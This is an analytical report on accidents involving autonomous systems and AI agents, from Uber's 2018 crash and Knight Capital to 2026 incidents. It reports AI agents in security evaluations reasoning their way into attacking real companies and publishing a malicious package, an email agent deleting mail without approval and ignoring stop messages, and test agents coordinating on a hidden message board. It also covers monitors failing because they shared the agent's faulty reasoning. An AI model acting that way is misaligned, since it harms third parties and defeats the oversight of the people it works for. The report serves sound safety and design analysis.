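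Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the driver to take over. The driver was looking at a phone, and such inattention is common among people who supervise automation. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian.

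The car already had a separate check, Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, the braking system avoided the collision in 17.

### AI agents that attacked real companies, 2026

In 2026, three AI developers, Anthropic, Google and Meta, disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into real companies' systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, had built the exercises. In Anthropic's cases, each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers chose a fictional company name for one exercise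 and failed to notice that it matched a real website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements, and that it now saw biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task in its models.

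The faults differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and its name matched. The model carried on in all four runs. To see what would have stopped it, Anthropic's researchers restarted it partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence it saw. Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

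Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software registry, is the more worrying case. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. In the restarted runs, stronger hints that the environment was real made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

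An internal research model did stop its attack by itself. It had spent a good deal of time testing whether its surroundings were real and had wrongly concluded that they were a full replica of the internet. Later it found that a computer it had broken into belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this in July, but by September it thought the stop might have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of the restarted runs.

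Heather Adkins, a vice-president for security engineering at Google, said that Gemini believed three websites were within the scope of its test and stopped each time it realised a site belonged to a real company, as reported in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The three stops are encouraging, but the case of Anthropic's research model suggests that a few runs don't establish a fixed habit. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner that caused unintended internet access, according to Reuters (2026). It told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. In its August statements, Meta drew no conclusion about what the model had believed.

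Investigators should record every cause whose removal would have prevented the action. By this rule, Opus 4.7's case is a misidentification, because the model was wrong about what belonged to the exercise, and correcting that belief often changed its behaviour. Mythos 5's case fits the type less well. Weakening the model's professed belief that it was in a simulation did not stop it, so investigators should probably record overreach as well.

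The models' overseers noticed the incidents very late. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and others in April, but the company found none of them until July, when it searched old transcripts after a separate disclosure by OpenAI. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

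A network filter would have been a simpler safeguard because it works regardless of what the models believe. Irregular says that the instructions in one exercise included the internal addresses of the model's target. A filter that allowed connections only to those addresses would have blocked the first connection to the real website. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 incidents of agents acting outside their scope and found that in 20 of them the environment had let the action take effect.

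### Why a good alarm can usually be wrong

Suppose one radar track in 1,000 is hostile, and a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and mistakenly flags 1% of friendly ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are friendly. The classifier flags 99 of the hostile tracks and 999 of the friendly ones, so 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

Odds make it easier to extend the calculation to a second check. Before any alarm, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999. An alarm is 99 times as likely for a hostile track as for a friendly one, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999. A second check of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first, multiplies them by 99 again, to 9,801 to 999. A track that both checks flag is therefore hostile about 91% of the time. If the second check reads the same sensor in the same way, it confirms all 1,098 alarms and the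 figure stays at 9%.

Most real checks fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of the first check's false alarms come from a fault that also causes false alarms in the second, about 109 friendly tracks will fail both checks instead of 10, and the figure drops from 91% to 47%. The Tornado's power supply may have had a fault of this kind, if it disabled both forms of IFF.

The result also depends heavily on how rare the real targets are. The table keeps the same error rates throughout.

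| Hostile cases | One alarm is right | Two independent alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 for every 4,000 friendly | 2% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

The top row resembles the heavy missile attack for which Patriot's automatic mode made sense. The third row uses the Defense Science Board's rounded ratio for Iraq. Patriot's actual false-alarm rate must have been far below 1%, because a 1% rate would have flagged about 400 of the 41,000 coalition flights. Even so, nearly a fifth of the American engagements were mistakes.

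The last row is close to Irregular's problem. The company puts incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and existing monitors flag most of the models' legitimate attacks as suspicious because the exercises involve attacking. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second review by Claude found the four incidents already known and no others as severe.

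Anthropic's tests also provide direct evidence on independence. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same faulty reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the raw computer outputs one at a time without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The copies shared the original's training and presumably many of its blind spots, but they hadn't spent hours convincing themselves that the system was simulated.

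### When waiting is dangerous

For irreversible acts, these figures support getting confirmation from a source that is unlikely to share the agent's error, and waiting for it if delay would do little harm. Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the AI agents could have paused to ask the person running the test with little loss. An agent also needs a way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task.

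Uber's engineers badly misapplied something like this rule. They delayed the command to brake until the software was more certain of the hazard, but in the meantime the car kept travelling at 44 miles an hour. Holding back has to mean moving towards a safe state, which for a car with something in its lane usually means slowing down, whatever the object is. An unnecessary stop has drawbacks too, including the risk of a collision from behind, but slowing down at the first uncertain classification would have reduced them.

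Requiring a captain always to wait for confirmation before firing is difficult in self-defence, because the delay might lose the ship. In May 1987, a year before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the same waters. The *Stark* did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died.

The choice can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, A the loss if a real attack gets through, and M the loss from shooting a friendly aircraft. If waiting means certain loss in a real attack, and firing is sure to prevent it, firing is the better choice when

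p × A > (1 − p) × M

With p at 9%, firing is justified only if A is at least about ten times M. With p at 91%, it is justified even if A is only a tenth of M. A single alarm can therefore be enough to justify firing when a great many lives are at stake, though the person deciding will rarely know p, A or M with much confidence. There may also be a third option. A battery crew that suspects an anti-radiation missile is approaching can sometimes switch off the radar to remove the signal the missile follows, but this leaves the troops the battery protects with no defence against ballistic missiles while the radar is off.

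Much of the confirmation can be done in advance, without taking time from a crew under attack. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF by challenge and reply after takeoff, and fitting a cockpit warning for every way the device could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Basing the classification criteria on Iraq's known missiles would have been another advance measure.

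If a second check is quick enough to use, its remaining drawback is that it wrongly clears some real missiles. At the error rates above, requiring two alarms catches 98 missiles in 100 instead of 99. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, a commander might reasonably go back to requiring one. Against the nine missiles of 2003, requiring two would have let through about 0.09 more missiles on average.

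## Accident investigations: carrying out orders that no longer hold

An agent can identify its target correctly and still do harm because the order to act on it is out of date. Suppose a farmer tells an irrigation program to water a field for two hours every night. That order can go stale in three ways:

- The farmer withdraws the order, but the radio link is down and the cancellation never reaches the program.
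- The facts behind the order change, because a week of rain has soaked the field.
- The order loses a limit attached to it. A software update drops the two-hour limit, and the water runs until morning.

Each device would address a different failure: a better radio would deliver the cancellation, a moisture sensor would detect the rain, and a timer on the valve would shut off the water whatever the software did.

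### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router sent millions of orders that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the accident back to 2003 in its findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

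The router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old function called Power Peg did this using a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

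In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

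The defective code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were filled, but it did not send this information to the router. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

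Two of the farmer's problems occurred together here. Knight had withdrawn Power Peg, but the change never reached the eighth server. The old code had also lost the counter that would have stopped it once the 212 orders were filled.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring tool relied on someone to watch it, did not display the limits that person was supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

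That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Had the limit been able to stop orders, the 45 minutes of diagnosis would have mattered much less. But the account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading too.

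Two familiar safeguards, a price cap and a rollback, did not contain the problem. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap did not cover these 212, and a price cap is a poor defence against an order that is reasonable once but ruinous when repeated a thousand times. The engineers then tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders began to activate Power Peg on those servers as well. Restoring an earlier version of a program also restores the instructions it contained. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, which trading rules on kill switches also have to specify.

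The SEC concluded that a simple double-check by a second technician could have prevented the event. That is plausible, but the SEC was trying to show that Knight had broken a rule requiring risk controls, so its account focuses on the controls that were missing. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The sequence of events is well documented, but we can only guess whether someone who read "Power Peg disabled" at 8:01 would have understood it by 9:30.

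Knight had an earlier, smaller accident of a similar kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran a weekend test with artificial data and kept using that data to quote prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems might be relying on anything out of date.

### Minab, 2026

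On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. People ordered the strike, using AI software to help choose and prepare targets. Although no weapon selected the school on its own, the case belongs here because the order relied on outdated information.

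The building had been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Bloomberg found that the walls and entrances were finished in 2017 or earlier, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.

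In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it, but in a tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so almost seven years later the correction still had not reached anyone who would use it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

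Several later checks could have caught the error. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers normally look over targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There is also an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it. Military lawyers review targets too, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the mistake. An internet search would have been a better check, since the school had been online for years.

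*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software showed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is right, the alerts worked, and the strike went ahead because an unanswered alert did not block it. With an expiry date, the building would have dropped off the target list unless someone verified it again.

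The public still knows most of this only from leaks. Preliminary findings reached the press in March. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and on 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, advisers to the defense secretary told staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Anonymous officials may be well informed, but some presumably work for offices that would like another office to take the blame.

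### Who or what was to blame at Minab

Much of the argument is about the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and recommends weapons. Its components included Anthropic's language model Claude. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to a common human failing in war. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images and search public listings faster than people can.

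Bloomberg's account of the unpublished review is more critical of the software. As Erfan summarises it, investigators named overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one in that role reviewed the site. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon simply "blames AI", overstates the article's findings.

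Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Its UK head told the BBC that Maven serves only as a guide. After the strike, the company added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The addition shows that such a check was feasible, though it is not an admission of fault.

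The reports also disagree about where the target came from. Albergotti thinks it was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says the school was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's part in the strike unclear.

On the evidence so far, the old classification was a cause and Maven's role is unproven. The records already listed the building as a military site, so the error did not originate with Maven. But American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the software had cut preparation from hours to minutes. That left people less time to notice an old entry, and some of them apparently thought the software would flag it. Palantir may be right that it was not responsible for checking the data, in which case Central Command needed to know who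 was.

### The OpenClaw mailbox, 2026

OpenClaw is a program that runs on a user's own computer and lets a language model work with email, files and other accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on social media that it had begun deleting emails from her inbox in bulk, although she had told it only to suggest which ones to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

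Yue said the assistant had lost the instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task exceeds that limit, the software may replace the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her condition. The assistant continued the task without it, much as Power Peg had kept running without its counter.

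This is one user's account, and no investigator has examined the logs in public. The explanation does fit the fact that the same arrangement had worked well on a small practice inbox, which would never have filled the model's memory. A trial on a small inbox can show that an agent understands an instruction, but not that the instruction will still be in its context after 5,000 emails. Experiments that deliberately remove constraints from an agent's context test the explanation more directly.

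The stop messages failed for a related reason. A message typed into a chat is more text for the model to process, so whether the agent obeys depends on when the software delivers the message and how the model interprets it. Ending the program from the computer depends on neither. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people can stop or undo depends critically on how the agent is set up, not only on the model. With the same model and the same instruction, Yue would have kept her messages if her mail program had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button.

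### Orders that end by themselves

A cancellation works only if it reaches the agent. Giving an order an expiry time avoids this problem, because the agent stops if it receives no new instruction. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines applies the same idea. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A drifting mine can't be told that the war is over or that an approaching ship is neutral, so it needs a built-in time limit.

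The same convention requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from the moorings that keep them where their owner chose. An email assistant can follow the same principle if the permission to delete is stored outside the model's memory and the mail server refuses to delete anything when that permission is missing.

A heartbeat is an expiry with a very short period. The overseer's system sends a signal every few seconds, and the agent's order lapses if the signals stop. The designer has to decide how many missing signals to tolerate. Suppose a signal goes out every ten seconds and 1% get lost at random. An agent that halts at the first missing signal will halt about 29 times in an eight-hour night. One that waits for three missing signals in a row will halt by mistake on about one night in 350, but it will take some 20 seconds longer to stop when contact is really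 lost. Real connections tend to fail for minutes at a time, so the second agent would halt by mistake more often than this estimate suggests.

A heartbeat shows that the overseer is connected, but not that anyone has thought about the order. Knight's servers were online throughout, so an automatic signal would have renewed Power Peg every few seconds for 45 minutes. If an order may have lost its purpose, a person has to renew it or a program has to check the facts again.

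The limits on time and area in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 likewise keep an autonomous weapon from acting on an old order indefinitely. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact could not choose new targets, but it could still attack those an operator had already selected. That is reasonable when the selection is ten minutes old. None of these limits would have helped at Minab, because the missiles reached the intended place at the intended time. The outdated information was in a database entry, which needed its own time limit.

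### How fast a list of facts goes bad

How long such a limit should be depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose that entries in a target list go out of date at a steady rate of 5% a year. The share still correct after *t* years is then

S(t) = e^(−0.05t)

where e is about 2.718. After ten years S is 0.61, so about 61% of the entries still hold and 39% do not. To keep the risk for every entry below 1%, someone has to recheck it before S falls to 0.99. That happens after −ln(0.99) / 0.05 = 0.201 years, or about 73 days.

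| Time since the last check | Entries out of date | Expected number among 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| 73 days | 1% | 10 |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 49 |
| 7 years | 30% | 295 |
| 10 years | 39% | 393 |

The 5% is an assumption to illustrate the method. A rented office can change hands in a month, so it makes sense to check it far more often than a runway, which may stay a runway for 50 years. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that the Minab data were roughly nine years out of date. Even if only 1% of entries became wrong each year, about 9% would be wrong after nine years.

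Checking every entry every 73 days means five checks a year, most of them on places that nobody will ever attack. Rechecking only the chosen targets, two days before the strike, takes far less work and leaves a smaller risk, but the rechecks must be finished within those 48 hours. At an hour per target, rechecking 1,000 targets would keep 21 people working without a break. Commanders who plan a large opening attack can foresee this and start rechecking earlier, or strike fewer targets on the first day.

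A hurried check will also miss some changes. Suppose reviewers overlook one in ten and never reject a valid target. They would remove 354 of 1,000 ten-year-old entries and leave 39 bad ones among the remaining 646, or 6%. If the list had been checked every 73 days, they would leave one bad entry in about 990. Last-minute rechecking therefore works best on a list already in fair condition.

For ordinary software, the recheck can take almost no effort. An agent ordered to empty an unused folder can check, just before deleting anything, whether anyone has changed a file there since the order. If someone has, the agent should leave the folder alone and ask. The law of war similarly requires people who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. According to Just Security, it is doubtful that years-old data met this standard at Minab, where the school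 was visible in unclassified satellite images.

### When an order expires too soon

Short time limits can also cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. An order to transfer money may expire after the agent has debited one account but before it has credited the other. An agent reorganising a customer database may stop with half the records in the new format, so that neither the old program nor the new one can read them all.

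The remedy is to let an order expire only between self-contained steps. The agent finishes or reverses the transfer it has begun, then starts no more. This delays a full stop by the length of one step, so designers should keep the steps short. Some actions have no good stopping point. A cruise missile still has to come down if its order lapses in mid-flight. Even at Knight, stopping the router left the firm with billions of dollars in positions it had to close.

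Renewals take up people's time as well. Where an order runs continuously, a rough calculation can balance the two costs. Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, λ the rate at which such orders go stale per year, and *D* the loss per year of running while stale. If renewals come every *T* years, an order that goes stale will run on for about *T*/2 before anyone notices. The yearly cost is about

c/T + λDT/2

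and it is lowest when T = √(2c / λD).

Suppose a standing purchase order takes $50 of a manager's time to review, goes stale at a constant rate averaging once every two years (λ = 0.5), and wastes $100,000 a year once stale. It is then best to review the order about every 16 days, which brings the combined cost of reviews and waste to about $2,200 a year. Yearly reviews would raise that total to about $25,000, nearly all of it waste, and daily reviews would raise it to about $18,000, nearly all of it the manager's time.

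The formula works only if the manager reads the order properly each time, and daily renewal makes that less likely. Somebody who has confirmed the same purchase on 200 mornings will probably confirm it on the 201st without looking. Central Command's staff had alerts about old intelligence and went ahead anyway. If every target on a list carries a warning, the warnings do little to help staff identify which one is a school, so it is better to reserve renewals for orders that could do serious harm and have a program recheck the rest.

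## Accident investigations: harm that arises between agents

An agent can see its surroundings correctly, follow a current order and stay within its authority, yet still contribute to harm it would not have caused alone. Investigators then have to examine how the agents responded to one another. The smallest well-documented case involves two booksellers selling the same book.

### Two booksellers and one book

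In spring 2011 a researcher in a fruit-fly laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Eisen, the head of the laboratory, recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that 15 used copies were on sale from $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Both sellers of new copies let programs set their prices. One seller, profnath, charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other, bordeebook, charged 1.270589 times profnath's. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's likely explanation. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin, while bordeebook probably had no copy and needed a markup to cover buying one elsewhere.

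In each round, the two rules together multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. A price that starts at *p* therefore reaches

p × 1.2684ⁿ

after *n* rounds, a rise of about 27% a round. A $40 book passes $1 million in the 43rd round. When the researcher looked, bordeebook's rule put its own copy at about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would take that to $23.7 million. That is where the price peaked, at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports, profnath noticed. Profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. As long as both rules kept running, the climb could begin again.

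The number 1.2684 is the product of the two programs' pricing factors and appears in neither program. Anyone inspecting only one program would have found a sensible rule, because whether the prices rise or fall depends on whether that product is above or below 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

Anyone who glanced at the price the programs produced would have known that something was wrong, and a $500 cap in either program would have stopped the increases in the 11th round. The sellers also had plenty of time to intervene, and they risked losing at most one book sale.

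### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. That September, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report on the causes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

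The joint report begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

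In a calm market, heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a contract for seconds and then resell it, often to one another. According to the joint report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each resale added to the volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose.

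A small model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let *V* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, *s* the number of contracts the program sells per minute, and *m* the number of times each of those contracts changes hands, counting the first sale. Total volume is then V + ms. The program sells 9% of it, so

s = 0.09(V + ms), which gives s = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

With V at 10,000 contracts, the program sells 989 a minute if nobody resells, 1,636 if each contract changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Once *m* passes about 11, the formula gives no steady rate, and sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts or the resales slow down. Real traders don't resell at a fixed rate, so the model shows how the mechanism works but doesn't estimate how large it was on the day.

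By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that owns the exchange, told the Senate that several traders then sold 1,100 contracts, which lowered the price by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. That drop triggered an automatic rule, and the exchange paused all E-mini trading for five seconds.

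During the five-second pause, a long time for a trading program, nobody could race to sell, but anyone willing to buy could enter an order. When trading resumed, the E-mini's price steadied, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Tests of circuit breakers address whether a pause in one market can protect the others.

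### How much one seller explains

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the attention the joint report gave to one seller, a fund. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

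CME Group had an interest in defending both its market and a customer, but its figures show that the program's selling can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell and about 40,000 as it recovered, following the same rule throughout. Even so, a small share of sales can do a lot of damage when few buyers remain, and the program had been using up buyers for 13 minutes by the time the price reached its lowest point.

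Kirilenko and colleagues also conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a given price just before it moved, which left slower traders with a worse price. This probably makes it more expensive for other firms to stand ready to buy at all times, so they hold back. The researchers could not measure that expense directly because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the researchers published their first results.

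In 2015, five years after the crash, American authorities identified another possible contributor, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, which makes other traders think that many people want to sell. The CFTC alleged that his program had put almost $200 million of pressure on the E-mini price for over two hours before the plunge. Its 2016 order found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. According to the CFTC, he had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the week before the order. Hedgeweek reported, citing the order, that his fake orders made up between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders on display.

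Sarao's orders can hardly have been the main cause of the crash. His program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that three professors, Aldrich, Laughlin and former SEC commissioner Grundfest (Fortune, 2016), examined the day's trading by the millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They blamed the state of the market combined with a large sell order carried out in a particularly disruptive way, which supports the joint report. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, but neither charge required him to have caused the crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he received a year of home detention after helping the government identify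 other cheats.

Sarao intended to mislead other traders, so his own orders fall outside the definition of an unintended action. The reactions of other traders' programs fit the definition, because he did not control those programs and their operators did not want a crash. The exchange's pause was triggered by price, so it could stop the fall in E-minis years before anyone had identified Sarao.

### Amazon's cloud outage, October 2025

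Interaction effects can also occur among programs that one company runs for a shared purpose. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and the effects lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that maintain the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book.

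One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses of working machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the newest plan into force. They work independently so that updates continue if one of them breaks down. That night two of the copies collided:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and Enactor B put the latest one into force.
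3. Enactor A finally got through and wrote its old plan over B's new one.
4. Enactor B ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and deleted the plan that A had just put into force.

The deletion left the database with no addresses and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to correct it by hand. AWS does not explain why A was so slow.

The accident is partly a stale order. A's check was out of date by the time A acted on it, and repeating the check just before writing would have prevented the outage. It is also an interaction effect. A's slowness would have done little harm if A had been working alone, and if B's clean-up had been blocked from deleting a plan in use, customers would only have had a somewhat outdated list of addresses. Removing either fault would have prevented the outage, so investigators should record both. Redundancy, a common safeguard,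 would not have helped, because the collision required more than one Enactor.

AWS engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but customers then had trouble starting new virtual machines. Each physical server holds a lease, which a management program has to renew every few minutes. The renewals depended on the database, so leases lapsed throughout the outage. When the database came back, the management program tried to restore all of them. The work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

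Admitting all requests at once can be slower than making some of them wait. For example, a manager program might process 100 requests a second, divide its capacity equally among the requests it has admitted, and drop any that take more than 60 seconds. If it admits 10,000 requests together, each needs 100 seconds, so all of them time out. If an engineer admits 5,000 and holds back the rest, the first group finishes in 50 seconds and the second in another 50.

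AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. Another automatic safeguard then disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Its health checks tested new machines before their network connections were ready, so it kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

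AWS has since announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. It also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. AWS could do all this because it owned and could see every program involved.

### OpenAI's message board, 2026

OpenAI also owned all the agents in its most serious incident of 2026, but the people in charge did not realise the agents were working together. In July, models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many of the agents were supposed to work alone on separate tasks. They found they could leave notes for one another on a shared internal service, which they used as a message board.

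The first note, on 12 May, only asked other agents for a missing file. According to CPO Magazine, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted 1,206 agents that had found the board between 26 June and 13 July, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

The board let agents pool discoveries that probably none of them would have made alone. Say an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents never communicate, the chance that any of them makes all three is about 0.1%. If they share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the chance that the group collects all three is above 99.99%.

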